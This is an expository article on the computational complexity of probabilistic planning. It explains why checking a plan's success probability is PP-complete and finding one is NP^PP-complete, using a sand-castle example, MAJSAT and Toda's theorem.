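# The complexity of computing a plan's probability of success

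## Plans with uncertain outcomes and the question of their success probability

Probabilistic planning is the part of artificial intelligence research that deals with plans whose actions can have more than one outcome. For example, a robot climbing a ramp may slip, and a repair may not hold. The probability that such a plan reaches its goal is called its success probability. A reviewer who has to approve the plan will want to determine this probability from the plan and a model of the world, which gives the chance of each outcome of each action.

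The plan and the model together determine the probability of success, but calculating it can take an enormous amount of work. Most models of realistic size describe the world by variables, true-or-false facts such as "the valve is open", because a list of every possible situation would be too long to write down. No known method finds the success probability quickly in every case for such models. Computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory they need, makes this difficulty precise. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) applied the theory to both checking a plan and finding one, and showed that checking is "PP-complete", a term explained below.

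### The planning model

Littman and colleagues define a planning domain as having a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. Each state describes everything the model represents at one moment. One state is the starting state, and some are goal states. The transition function t(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Whoever carries out the plan can always see the current state, so the only uncertainty is about which state each action will lead to.

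The simplest plan is a fixed sequence of actions, called a totally ordered plan. An acyclic plan can branch, with the next action depending on the outcome of the last one, but it never repeats a step. A plan's horizon is the number of steps for which it runs. The reviewer supplies a threshold θ, the success probability that the plan must exceed.

A trajectory is a possible sequence of states under a plan, from the starting state through the state after each action. Its probability is the product of its transition probabilities. The plan's success probability is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that end in a goal state. Littman and colleagues call this sum the value of the plan.

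### Building a sand castle

The worked example is building a sand castle. Two variables, moat and castle, give four states. Initially there is neither a moat nor a castle, and the goal is a standing castle. Digging creates a moat with probability 1/2 if there is none and leaves an existing moat intact. Building succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat to hold off the waves and 1/4 if there is none. Once built, the castle remains standing. A failed attempt to build destroys an existing moat with probability 1/2.

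Take the plan dig, dig, build. Three trajectories lead to a castle:

- The first dig makes the moat and the building succeeds: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.
- The first dig fails, the second makes the moat, and the building succeeds: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.
- Both digs fail and the building succeeds anyway: 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16.

The total is 7/16, or 0.4375. The same result follows more quickly from the 3/4 probability that a moat exists after two digs, since 3/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.4375.

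A branching plan can dig up to three times, stop digging as soon as there is a moat, and then build. The probability that there is still no moat after three digs is 1/8, so the plan's success probability is 7/8 × 1/2 + 1/8 × 1/4 = 0.46875. This is higher than for the fixed sequence, and the branching plan needs only 1.75 digs on average, while the fixed sequence always needs two. The higher success probability comes from the possible third dig, since digging three times without checking for a moat and then building also reaches 0.46875. Checking for the moat only reduces the average number of digs.

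Adding up trajectories one by one soon gets out of hand, since every uncertain step can double their number. A better method keeps a running total for each state and updates all the totals after each action. Here it is for the longer plan dig, dig, build, dig, build, with the two castle states merged into one column:

| After | Neither | Moat only | Castle |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
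| dig | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| dig | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| build | 6/16 | 3/16 | 7/16 |
| dig | 3/16 | 6/16 | 7/16 |
| build | 15/64 | 6/64 | 43/64 |

The last entry, 43/64, is 0.671875. Reordering the same five actions as dig, dig, dig, build, build lowers the success probability to 0.65625, because the last dig then comes before the first building attempt and cannot replace a moat wrecked when that attempt fails.

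These figures are exact, but only relative to the model. Suppose that on the real beach a dig makes a moat only one time in three. Then dig, dig, build succeeds with probability 5/9 × 1/2 + 4/9 × 1/4 = 7/18, about 0.389. A reviewer with a threshold of 0.4 would have approved the plan because the calculation, though correct, used the wrong probability for a dig. The complexity results cover only the calculation and take the transition probabilities as known. Finding trustworthy probabilities is a separate problem that computing power cannot solve.

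### Flat and succinct domains

The sand castle has four states, so one can write out its full transition function as a four-by-four table for each action. A model written this way is called a flat domain. In a flat domain, updating the running totals takes at most one multiplication per table entry at each step, so the work is at most proportional to the size of the model times the length of the plan.

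A model of a warehouse or a computer network with thirty true-or-false variables is small, but it has 2^30 states, about a billion. The transition table for a single action would have 2^60 entries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a binary number of 60 digits exceeds the estimated age of the universe in seconds.

Planning domains are usually written in a succinct form, also called propositional or factored, which gives rules for how each variable changes instead of a table of transitions. In the notation of Littman and colleagues, each action has one small decision tree per variable. In the castle tree for the building action, an existing castle stays. If there is no castle, one goes up with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. The moat tree comes second and can refer to the new value of castle, so the moat's collapse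 can depend on whether the building attempt failed. The probability of a whole transition is the product of the probabilities at the leaves reached in each tree. For instance, going from "moat only" to "neither" requires the castle to fail (1/2) and the moat to collapse (1/2), so its probability is 1/4.

The results do not depend on this notation. Planning researchers also use two-stage temporal Bayes networks, which are diagrams of how the variables at one step influence those at the next, and a format called probabilistic state-space operators. Each can be translated into the others with only a moderate increase in length. Goldsmith, Littman and Mundhenk (2013) note in *The Complexity of Plan Existence and Evaluation in Probabilistic Domains*, a 1997 conference paper that went online later, that a bad succinct description can be as large as the flat table. The interesting case is a short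 description, in which n variables and a page of rules represent 2^n states.

Some computations remain easy in a succinct domain. Given a state and an action, a computer can draw a random next state by working through the trees and tossing a weighted coin at the end of each. It can also compute the probability of any single transition, and so of any single trajectory, by multiplication. Summing the probabilities of all successful trajectories is difficult because there may be too many to list, and the method of running totals used in the beach example would now need a total for each of a billion states.

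### Two yes-or-no questions

Complexity theory deals mostly in decision problems, which have the answer yes or no, and so Littman and colleagues put the reviewer's question in that form. Plan evaluation is the question whether a given plan, in a given domain, has a success probability greater than θ. At θ = 0.45, the plan dig, dig, build gets a no and the branching plan a yes. (Goldsmith and her coauthors had first written "at least θ", which differs only when the probability lands exactly on the threshold.)

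Plan existence is the question of whether any plan of bounded size has a success probability above the threshold. Littman and colleagues bound the size for a practical reason. In some domains, the only plans that succeed often enough could take exponential space to write down, and knowing that such a plan exists helps nobody. So they consider only plans roughly as long as the domain description, or shorter.

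On the beach one can settle plan existence by trying everything. There are eight fixed sequences of three actions:

| Sequence | Success probability |
|---|---|
| build, build, build | 0.578 |
| dig, build, build | 0.563 |
| build, dig, build | 0.531 |
| dig, dig, build | 0.438 |
| build, build, dig | 0.438 |
| dig, build, dig | 0.375 |
| build, dig, dig | 0.25 |
| dig, dig, dig | 0 |

Over three steps, trying to build the castle every time is more likely to succeed than any sequence that includes digging the moat. So at θ = 0.5 the answer for three-step sequences is yes, though looking only at dig, dig, build would not have shown this. With ten actions and twenty steps, there are 10^20 sequences, each with its own success probability to compute.

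### How complexity theory grades problems

In complexity theory, a "problem" is a family of questions, called instances. Plan evaluation is one problem, and each combination of domain, plan and threshold is an instance of it. The size of an instance is the length of its description. Theorists judge a solution method by its worst case, the largest number of steps it needs on any instance of size n. If that number grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, the method runs in polynomial time. Polynomial growth is usually contrasted with exponential growth, such as 2^n. At n = 30, n² is 900 and 2^n is about a billion. At n = 60, n² is 3,600 and 2^n is about 10^18.

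The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that polynomial time is the accepted standard for a feasible method. The standard is crude, since a method that takes n^50 steps meets it but is useless, while a problem that is hard in the worst case may be easy on the instances that come up in practice. Whether a method meets the standard also depends on how the instance is written down, so the choice between flat and succinct domains matters a great deal. A method that goes through all the states once takes time polynomial in the length of a flat description but exponential in the number of variables of a succinct one.

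**P** is the class of decision problems that have a polynomial-time method.

**NP** is the class of decision problems in which every yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding the proof may be harder. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone with access to the data can check every pair in a given list of 300 names, but Fortnow writes that nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying all groups of that size. Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true, is also in NP.

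**co-NP** is defined like NP, but with a short, checkable proof for every "no" answer instead of every "yes". The problem of deciding whether a formula has no satisfying assignment is in co-NP, because a single satisfying assignment proves that the answer is no.

**PSPACE** is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. For example, a program can try all 2^n assignments to a formula one after another, reusing the same memory for each and keeping only a counter.

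Theorists use reductions to compare problems. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. Any fast method for B then gives a fast method for A, since an instance of A can be translated and solved as an instance of B. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. NP-complete problems are thus the most difficult ones in NP, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them. Fortnow counts tens of thousands of NP-complete problems, including satisfiability and the friendship problem.

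"Hard" here means hard relative to other problems. A proof that a problem is NP-hard shows that it is at least as difficult as every problem in NP, but not how difficult that is.

The last tool is the oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers any question of a certain kind in a single step. Theorists write it as an exponent, so NP^PP is the class of problems that one could solve by guessing an answer and checking it with an oracle for the class PP.

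### Counting and majorities

PP and its companion #P are less familiar than NP, and they are the classes that matter most for success probabilities. A small formula is enough to introduce them:

(x or y) and (x or z)

A formula of this shape, an "and" of clauses that are each an "or" of variables or their negations, is in conjunctive normal form (CNF). Three variables have eight possible assignments. If x is true, both clauses hold for all four assignments of y and z. If x is false, they hold only when y and z are both true. So five of the eight assignments satisfy the formula.

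Satisfiability is the NP question of whether a formula has at least one satisfying assignment. The formula here does, because setting x = true satisfies it. The counting question is how many satisfying assignments it has, and the answer is 5. **#P** (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of problems that involve counting solutions when each solution can be checked quickly. Because the answer is a number, #P is a class of functions rather than a class of yes-or-no problems.

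**PP**, short for probabilistic polynomial time, is the class of yes-or-no problems that can be answered by deciding whether more than half of all possibilities pass a quick check. For formulas, this is MAJSAT, the problem of deciding whether more than half of the assignments satisfy a given formula. Here five of eight do, so the answer is yes. Changing the second clause to (not x or z) lowers the count to four, which is exactly half, so the answer becomes no.

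Showing that most assignments satisfy a formula is much harder than showing that one does. For a formula with 30 variables, a satisfying assignment fits on one line, while a list that proves a majority would need more than 536 million lines. A majority also counts if it exceeds half by only one assignment out of about a billion.

The small formula also illustrates the link between counting solutions and computing a plan's probability of success. If a fair coin toss sets each variable, the formula is true with probability 5/8, which is the number of solutions divided by the number of possible assignments. MAJSAT is then a threshold question with θ = 1/2. An exact count offers less of an advantage over a yes-or-no answer about the majority than it may seem. Littman and colleagues cite a 1991 theorem by the computer scientist Seinosuke Toda, which shows that a polynomial-time program with an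 oracle for PP, the class of majority questions, can solve exactly the same decision problems as one with an oracle for #P, the class of counting problems.

Asked of formulas, the typical questions of the various classes are these:

| Class | Typical question about a formula |
|---|---|
| P | Does this particular assignment satisfy it? |
| NP | Does any assignment satisfy it? |
| co-NP | Does no assignment satisfy it? |
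| #P | How many assignments satisfy it? |
| PP | Do more than half of the assignments satisfy it? |
| NP^PP | Can one fix some variables so that most settings of the rest satisfy it? |
| PSPACE | Is there an x such that for every y there is a z, and so on, that satisfies it? |

The yes-or-no classes form a chain, in which ⊆ means that each class lies inside the next one or equals it:

P ⊆ NP ⊆ PP ⊆ NP^PP ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ EXP

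The class co-NP also lies between P and PP, and EXP is the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Theorists have proved that P differs from EXP. Most believe that P also differs from each of the classes from NP to PSPACE, but nobody has proved it. Fortnow notes in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, late November 2026) that it is also still unknown whether the functions in #P can be computed in polynomial time.

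In a flat domain, evaluating fixed sequences and acyclic plans is in P, and the running totals in the beach example are a practical way to do it. Littman and colleagues proved that in a succinct domain, evaluating these plans is PP-complete and plan existence is NP^PP-complete.

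## Why checking a fixed plan against a threshold is PP-complete

Goldsmith and two colleagues first proved in 1997 that plan evaluation in succinct domains is PP-complete, and the three reworked the proof for their 1998 journal paper.

The proof has two parts. The first reduces MAJSAT, the problem of deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy a Boolean formula, to plan evaluation. MAJSAT is PP-complete, so plan evaluation is at least as hard as every problem in PP. The second part shows that plan evaluation is in PP, and so is no harder than MAJSAT. Because fixed sequences are a special case of acyclic plans, proving hardness for fixed sequences and membership for acyclic plans establishes both results for both kinds of plan.

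### From a formula to a one-step plan

Take any CNF formula with n variables and m clauses. Littman and colleagues turn it into a planning domain with n + m + 2 true-or-false variables, all false at the start. There is one for each variable of the formula, one for each clause, and two more with the names "satisfied" and "done". The domain has a single action, evaluate, which sets the variables in this order:

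1. Each variable of the formula becomes true or false by a fair coin toss.
2. Each clause variable becomes true if the tosses make at least one part of that clause true.
3. "Satisfied" becomes true if all the clause variables are true.
4. "Done" becomes true.

The goal is to make "satisfied" true, and the plan is to carry out evaluate once.

Only the coin tosses are random. Each of the 2^n assignments comes up with probability 1/2^n, and the plan succeeds exactly when the assignment satisfies the formula. Therefore

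success probability = number of satisfying assignments / 2^n

and this exceeds 1/2 exactly when the answer to the MAJSAT question is yes.

The translation takes only polynomial time, because the decision tree for a clause needs only one test for each variable in the clause, and the tree for "satisfied" needs one test per clause. The domain is therefore about as long as the formula. A formula with 30 variables and 100 clauses becomes a domain with 132 variables and a plan one step long. ("Done" has no function here. It prevents a second use of evaluate, which matters when Littman and colleagues reuse the domain to study the search for a plan.)

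### A worked formula and the problem of ties

Here is the construction for a small formula:

(x1 or not x2) and (not x1 or x3)

The domain has seven variables and so 128 states, of which evaluate can reach eight, one for each assignment.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true | yes |
| true | true | false | true | false | no |
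| true | false | true | true | true | yes |
| true | false | false | true | false | no |
| false | true | true | false | true | no |
| false | true | false | false | true | no |
| false | false | true | true | true | yes |
| false | false | false | true | true | yes |

Four of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so the plan succeeds with probability exactly 1/2. It passes a test that requires at least 1/2, as in the 1997 paper, but fails one that requires more than 1/2, as in the 1998 paper.

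Definitions of PP differ in the same way. Gill defined the class in *Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Turing Machines* (1977). Fortnow and Reingold report in *PP is Closed Under Truth-Table Reductions* that the original condition was a probability of at least 1/2. Krötzsch's lecture slides *Complexity Theory* (2020) require a probability of more than 1/2 for a yes and at most 1/2 for a no.

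The choice between "at least" and "more than" doesn't matter for the theory. The success probability in the example has to be a multiple of 1/8, so "at least 1/2" means the same as "more than 7/16". With n variables, lowering the threshold by 1/2^(n+1) lets "more than" replace "at least" in the same way. A reviewer still has to say which rule applies, because this plan passes under "at least 1/2" and fails under "more than 1/2".

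The 1997 proof used a different domain, with a starting state, one state for each assignment, an accepting state and a rejecting state. The plan performs the same action twice. The action first leads to the state for a random assignment, then to the accepting state if that assignment satisfies the formula and to the rejecting state if not. The three-variable formula needs 11 states, and a formula with 30 variables needs over a billion.

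Writing this out as a flat domain would take exponential time, so it would not work as a reduction. Goldsmith and colleagues instead described the domain with a small circuit of logic gates that computes the probability of any given transition. They noted that it is unclear how to convert such circuits quickly into the formats that planning researchers use. The 1998 proof constructs the decision trees directly, so it proves hardness for those formats without a conversion.

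### What the construction leaves out

The hardness proof uses a one-step plan in a domain with only one action, where every probability is 0, 1/2 or 1. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from long plans or from choosing between actions. The state is fully observable, but whoever carries out the fixed plan has nothing left to decide. Goldsmith and colleagues remark that observability matters very little once a plan of this kind is given.

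What remains is a number of independent coin tosses and a goal that depends on all of them together. A sceptic could object that evaluate is an unrealistic action, since it changes every variable at once. But one can break it up. Let one action toss the coin for each variable. Let another handle each appearance of a variable in a clause, and mark the clause as true if that appearance makes it true. Finally, let one action per clause cancel an "all clear" variable if the clause is still false. For the formula above this takes 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 steps. Each action changes one variable and looks at no more than one other, and the success probability is still 1/2. Simple actions are therefore no protection as long as the plan may be about as long as the formula. (Restricting the formula itself can help. If all its clauses are short, some threshold questions become easy.)

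Measuring plans by expected reward instead of success probability does not make the problem easier. Littman and colleagues sketch an argument by Anne Condon for the case where rewards are discounted by a factor γ at each step. All rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the process is changed to stop after each step with probability 1 − γ. When it stops, it enters the goal with probability equal to the rescaled reward for that step, and otherwise enters a failure state. (The formulas in the 1998 paper leave out the failure state, but the argument needs it.) The probability of ending in the goal is then the expected discounted total of the rescaled rewards, multiplied by 1 − γ. Conversely, success probability is the expected reward when reaching the goal earns 1 and everything else earns 0.

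Littman and colleagues show that evaluation is also PP-complete for acyclic plans that are themselves in compact form, which can have exponentially many steps in total but only polynomially many on any one run. The same holds for plans that choose their next step at random.

### Why the problem belongs to PP

The other half of the proof shows that plan evaluation is in PP. A PP machine can be thought of as a program that tosses fair coins and always finishes in polynomial time. Its answer is yes if more than half of its equally likely runs end in "accept". The proof has to describe such a program for any domain, acyclic plan and threshold.

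The program simulates the plan. At each step it draws the new value of each variable from the decision trees, and at the end it accepts if it has reached the goal. If the probabilities in the trees have at most b binary digits, then b tosses are enough to draw one variable. With v variables and a horizon of h steps, the program needs at most N = v × b × h tosses. Wherever a run would need fewer, the program makes the missing tosses anyway and ignores them. This gives 2^N equally likely branches, and the share of branches that accept is the plan's success probability. (Littman and colleagues allow only b tosses for a whole step. That is too few in general, because a transition probability is a product of up to v numbers from the trees, but the larger count is still polynomial.)

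For the sand castle plan dig, dig, build, the program needs one toss for each dig and two for the building attempt, which succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there isn't. Four tosses make 16 branches. There is a moat in 12 of them, and the castle stands in 6 of those. It also stands in 1 of the 4 branches without a moat, for a total of 7 out of 16, the same value we got earlier by adding up trajectories.

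A PP machine compares this share with 1/2, but the reviewer's threshold θ may be any number. Littman and colleagues therefore add dummy branches. Before anything else, the program tosses one more coin. On heads it simulates the plan. On tails it ignores the plan and accepts with probability 1 − θ. If p is the plan's success probability, the program accepts with probability

p/2 + (1 − θ)/2

which is more than 1/2 exactly when p is more than θ.

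With θ = 0.45, a plan with 16 branches has to succeed in more than 0.45 × 16 = 7.2 of them, which is the same as more than 7 because the count is a whole number. So the program gets 16 dummy branches, of which 16 − 7 = 9 accept. The plan dig, dig, build succeeds in 7 branches, so 16 of the 32 branches accept in total. This is exactly half, so the answer is no. The branching sand castle plan needs five tosses and succeeds in 15 of 32 branches. Here 0.45 × 32 is 14.4, so 32 − 14 = 18 of the 32 dummy branches accept. The total is 33 of 64, one more than half, so the answer is yes.

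Padding the tree this way predates the planning result. In the 1977 conference paper *On the Difference Between One and Many*, Simon studied machines that accept when the number of accepting branches exceeds a given threshold. Simon padded the tree to show that these machines can solve exactly the same problems in polynomial time as Gill's probabilistic machines, whose threshold is always one half.

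Padding also gives a quick proof that NP is contained in PP. If the threshold is zero, all the dummy branches accept, so more than half of all branches accept exactly when at least one real branch does. *Probabilistic Complexity Classes* (López-Ortiz, 1991), a survey of PP, gives a longer proof with the same idea. Deciding whether a plan could succeed at all is therefore a special case of plan evaluation, and it is already NP-hard. In the evaluate domain, this means deciding whether the formula has a satisfying assignment.

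No fixed number of fair coin tosses can produce a probability such as 1/3 exactly. Littman and colleagues assume that all probabilities are binary fractions of polynomial length, and note that other formats could lead to rounding errors. A machine can handle 1/3 without rounding by tossing two coins and using three of the four outcomes for the thirds. On the fourth outcome, it abandons the run and accepts or rejects by a fair toss. Abandoned runs split evenly between accepting and rejecting, so they cannot change which side has the majority, provided that every branch, including the dummy ones, has the same chance of being abandoned. López-Ortiz uses similar "quit" branches in another proof.

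The argument holds only if the plan's horizon is at most polynomial in the size of the domain. An acyclic plan always meets this condition because it never repeats a step. A plan with loops can run for exponentially many steps, and evaluating it appears to be harder.

Membership in PP does not provide a practical way to check a plan, although the program it describes is easy to write and run. López-Ortiz compares PP with BPP, a class in which the probability of a correct answer must exceed 1/2 by some fixed amount. Running a program repeatedly and taking the majority answer works well for BPP. In PP the margin may be as small as one branch in 2^N, and a few thousand random runs would then split almost evenly whichever answer was right.

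Reviewers often have more than one limit to check, such as a chance of success above 0.9 and a chance of damage below 0.01. Each is a threshold question about the same plan. Gill asked whether PP is closed under intersection and union, meaning that joining two PP questions with "and" or "or" always gives another PP question. Neither he nor Simon could settle this, but Beigel, Reingold and Spielman later proved that it is. Fortnow and Reingold extended the result to any polynomial-time way of combining the answers, as long as all the questions are fixed before any is answered. A checklist of a hundred risk limits can therefore be written as a single, longer PP question.

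### From threshold answers to the exact probability

An oracle for plan evaluation, which decides whether a plan's success probability exceeds any chosen θ, can also be used to find the probability itself. The probability is a fraction with denominator 2^N, where N is the number of coin tosses in the simulation, so binary search finds it in about N queries.

In the three-variable example, the possible values are 0, 1/8, 2/8 and so on up to 1. The reviewer first asks whether the value exceeds 4/8. It doesn't, so it is at most 4/8. The reviewer then asks whether it exceeds 2/8. It does, which leaves 3/8 and 4/8. Finally, the reviewer asks whether it exceeds 3/8. It does, so the value is 4/8.

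This is binary search, in which every answer removes about half of the remaining candidates. With N tosses there are 2^N + 1 candidates, and N + 1 questions are always enough. For a plan of 100 steps in a domain with 30 variables and ten-digit binary probabilities, N is 30,000. The denominator then has 9,031 decimal digits, but 30,001 questions determine the fraction exactly. A reviewer would normally accept much less precision, and ten questions narrow the value to an interval of width 1/1,024.

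So a polynomial-time program can find the exact probability by asking polynomially many threshold questions. A single answer seems to contain less information. *The Power of the Middle Bit of a #P Function*, by Green, Köbler and colleagues, shows that if a polynomial-time program receives one binary digit of a count of solutions, the middle digit is at least as useful as any other, and the few digits at either end are apparently less useful. Asking whether at least half of all branches succeed is essentially asking for a digit at the upper end.

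### The exact probability is #P-hard

The evaluate domain also shows that computing a plan's exact success probability is #P-hard, even for plans with one step. Multiplying the plan's success probability by 2^n gives the number of satisfying assignments, which for the worked formula is 1/2 × 8 = 4. A fast method for computing success probabilities would therefore count the satisfying assignments of any CNF formula just as fast, and that counting problem is #P-complete. Computing the exact probability is also essentially no harder than #P, because multiplying it by 2^N gives a count of accepting branches, and #P is the class of such counts.

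Counting satisfying assignments is #P-complete because the standard translation from programs to formulas preserves the number of solutions. Each possibility that passes a quick check corresponds to exactly one satisfying assignment. Simon called such translations parsimonious and listed 21 counting problems that they connect, including problems about knapsacks, job schedules and round trips through a network. A polynomial-time method for any one of these problems would give one for all of them.

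MAJSAT requires one more adjustment because the translation introduces auxiliary variables. These leave the number of solutions unchanged but increase the number of assignments, so a majority becomes a small minority. Adding dummy assignments, which work like the dummy branches above, brings the threshold back to one half.

Counting solutions can be hard even when finding one is easy. Simon gives two examples from graph theory in which a fast method can tell whether a solution exists. A spanning tree is a set of links that connects all points of a network without forming a loop, and Kirchhoff's formula counts these trees quickly. A negative cycle is a loop whose link weights add up to less than zero. Finding out whether a network has one is easy, but deciding whether it has at least a given number of them is NP-hard. Similarly, a reviewer may easily see several ways for a plan to succeed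 but find their total probability too hard to compute.

### Toda's theorem

An oracle for PP is as useful as one for #P, which theorists write as P^PP = P^#P. A program with a PP oracle can find any count by binary search, and a program that can obtain exact counts can answer any PP question by comparing a count with half the total. Littman and colleagues cite a 1991 paper for this equality, and that paper also contains a much stronger result, known as Toda's theorem.

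Toda's theorem concerns the polynomial hierarchy, an extension of NP. Questions in NP have the form "is there an x such that ...?" One level up, they have the form "is there an x such that for every y ...?", and each further level adds another alternation. For example, "Is there a design such that for every fault there is a repair that works?" belongs to the third level. Toda proved that a polynomial-time program with an oracle for #P can answer every question in the hierarchy. Since one-step plans can encode any counting problem, a polynomial-time program with an oracle for their exact success probabilities can do the same. A fast method for computing those probabilities would therefore also give a fast way to answer questions like the one about designs, faults and repairs.

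*A Simple Proof of Toda's Theorem* (Fortnow, 2009) gives a short version of the argument in two stages. The first stage replaces "is there a solution?" with "is the number of solutions odd?" It uses Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani's method of adding random constraints to a formula to produce several new ones. If the original formula has no solution, neither do the new ones, but if it has any, then with high probability at least one new formula has exactly one solution, which is an odd number. Doing this for every level turns the whole question into whether a number is odd or even, and the answer is right for most of the random choices.

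The second stage finds out, with a single sum, for how many of the random choices the number of solutions is odd. Simply adding up the numbers of solutions would not work, because one choice may contribute 3 and another 5. Fortnow first puts each number m through the formula

g(m) = 3m² − 2m³

If m is even, g(m) is a multiple of 4, and if m is odd, it is one more than a multiple of 4. For example, g(2) = −4 and g(3) = −27, which is −28 + 1. Applying g a second time gives the same pattern with 16 in place of 4, and a third time with 256. Once this modulus is larger than the number of random choices, each choice with an odd number of solutions adds 1 to the remainder of the total and every other choice adds 0, so the remainder is the count that the program needs.

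All this takes polynomial time, but the formulas it produces are enormous. In *Algorithmic Aspects of Toda's Theorem*, Fried and Yaron (2025) implemented the first stage as a program that passes its final formula to a model counter, a tool that counts satisfying assignments. They calculate that the textbook construction turns a question with three quantifiers, 15 variables and 20 clauses into a formula with more than 300 million clauses.

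The size comes from copying the formula many times. For n variables, the random constraints are only guaranteed to succeed with probability 1/(8n), and they have to work for every setting of the variables in the remaining levels. Removing a block of 5 variables while 10 others remain, with a 5% chance of error, takes about 390 copies of the formula, and the numbers of copies for successive levels multiply. Fried and Yaron found constraints that succeed almost half the time and ways to avoid some of the copying, but their prototype is not yet competitive with established solvers. The step from MAJSAT to plan evaluation has no such overhead, because the evaluate domain is hardly longer than the formula it comes from.

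### Where the result comes from

The theory behind the theorem is about twenty years older than the theorem. Gill introduced probabilistic Turing machines, the formal model of coin-tossing programs, in 1974 and published the full account in 1977. Simon's 1975 thesis and 1977 paper started from the question of whether counting a problem's solutions is harder than deciding whether it has one. This is the question of whether PP is larger than NP, and it is still open. Littman and colleagues attribute the PP-completeness of MAJSAT to Gill's and Simon's combined results, while López-Ortiz credits Simon.

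In 1979 Valiant defined #P and showed that computing the permanent of a matrix, a relative of the determinant, is #P-complete. Another of his papers that year showed the same for a problem much closer to plan evaluation, computing the probability that two given points in a network stay connected when its links fail at random.

The idea reached artificial intelligence through Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how uncertain variables depend on one another. In 1996 Dan Roth showed that computing probabilities in such networks is #P-hard, and Goldsmith and colleagues cite this as their precedent. As a Bayesian network, the evaluate domain has a row of coins, a row of clauses that depend on the coins, and a final node for "satisfied". For a longer plan, the network can have a copy of all the variables for each step, with arrows from each copy to the next. The plan's success probability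 is then the probability that the goal variables in the last copy are all true.

Martin Mundhenk, Judy Goldsmith, Christopher Lusena and Eric Allender extended the classification to Markov decision processes, the standard model of step-by-step decisions under uncertainty. They published the work as a technical report in 1997 and as a journal article in 2000. They studied processes that run for a limited time, and varied how much of the state the decision maker can see, how compactly the process is described and what kind of policy is allowed.

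## Finding a good plan compared with checking one

Plan evaluation starts from a finished plan, whereas plan existence is the problem of deciding whether a good enough short plan exists. In a succinct domain, plan existence is NP^PP-complete for both fixed sequences and acyclic plans. Goldsmith and colleagues outlined a proof in 1997 using techniques from earlier work. A year later, Littman and colleagues replaced it with a short reduction from E-MAJSAT, a new problem about formulas.

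### Controllable variables

An instance of E-MAJSAT is a CNF formula whose variables fall into two groups. The planner sets the first group, and fair coin tosses set the second. The answer is yes if the planner can set the first group so that more than half of the assignments to the second satisfy the formula. (The E stands for "exists".) The problem is ordinary satisfiability when the planner sets every variable and MAJSAT when the planner sets none.

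The three-variable formula from the evaluate domain shows the difference that control makes:

(x1 or not x2) and (not x1 or x3)

If chance sets all three variables, the formula is true with probability 1/2. If the planner instead controls x3 and sets it to true, the second clause always holds. The first fails only if x1 is false and x2 is true, which is one case in four, so the probability rises to 3/4. Setting x3 to false would lower it to 1/4.

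| Planner controls | Best setting | Probability that the formula is true |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | – | 1/2 |
| x1 | true or false | 1/2 |
| x2 | false | 3/4 |
| x3 | true | 3/4 |
| x1 and x2 | both false | 1 |
| x1 and x3 | both true | 1 |
| x2 and x3 | x2 false, x3 true | 1 |

Controlling x1 alone doesn't help, but controlling x1 and either of the other variables guarantees success. So a planner can't find out which choices matter by trying them one at a time.

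### Why plan existence is NP^PP-complete

Membership in NP^PP is easy to show. A plan of bounded size is short enough to guess in polynomial time, and because plan evaluation is in PP, one query to a PP oracle determines whether the plan is good enough.

To prove hardness, Littman and colleagues extend the evaluate domain. The variables are the same and all start false, but each controllable variable now has an action ("set-x1", "set-x2" and so on) that makes it true. The planner keeps a variable false by omitting its action. Evaluate now tosses coins only for the variables that the planner doesn't control, then checks the clauses as before. The goal is for both "satisfied" and "done" to be true, and θ is 1/2.

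In the example with x3 controllable, the plan that only runs evaluate succeeds with probability 1/4, because x3 stays false. The plan that runs set-x3 and then evaluate succeeds with probability 3/4. So a good enough plan exists, and the answer to the E-MAJSAT question is also yes.

The two answers agree for every formula. If a good setting exists, a plan that performs the matching set actions and then evaluate has a success probability above 1/2. Conversely, any plan that succeeds must use evaluate, since no other action makes "done" true, and the set actions before it give a setting of the controllable variables. Branching doesn't help, because the set actions have certain outcomes, so a plan has nothing to react to before evaluate, and "done" blocks a second attempt afterwards. Without that variable, a branching plan could toss the coins again after a failure and raise a chance of 1/2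 to 3/4.

It remains to show that E-MAJSAT is itself NP^PP-hard, which Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk do in an appendix. A program in NP^PP may ask its oracle many questions, and each may depend on the answers to the ones before. A 1991 result by Jacobo Torán shows that one question, asked after all the guessing, is enough. One way to see this is to let the program guess the oracle's answers too. All the questions are then fixed, and by the theorem of Fortnow and Reingold, checking all the guessed answers together is one PP question. That question can take the form of a MAJSAT formula that depends on the guesses. The standard translation from programs to formulas combines the guessing and the question into a single formula, in which the guessed bits are the controllable variables. (The argument needs clauses of any length, and E-MAJSAT with short clauses is a separate case.)

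A yes answer to plan existence does not supply the plan, but further questions can find it one action at a time. In the sand castle problem with three steps and θ = 0.5, the first question is whether any good enough sequence starts with dig, and the answer is yes. The answer for dig, dig is no, so the second action has to be build. The answer for dig, build, dig is also no, so the plan is dig, build, build, with a success probability of 0.563. To ask the oracle about a particular opening, one changes the domain so that any other opening leads to a dead end. With ten actions and twenty steps, this method needs at most 200 questions, although there are 10^20 possible sequences. Finding the best plan, here build, build, build at 0.578, requires a binary search over θ first.

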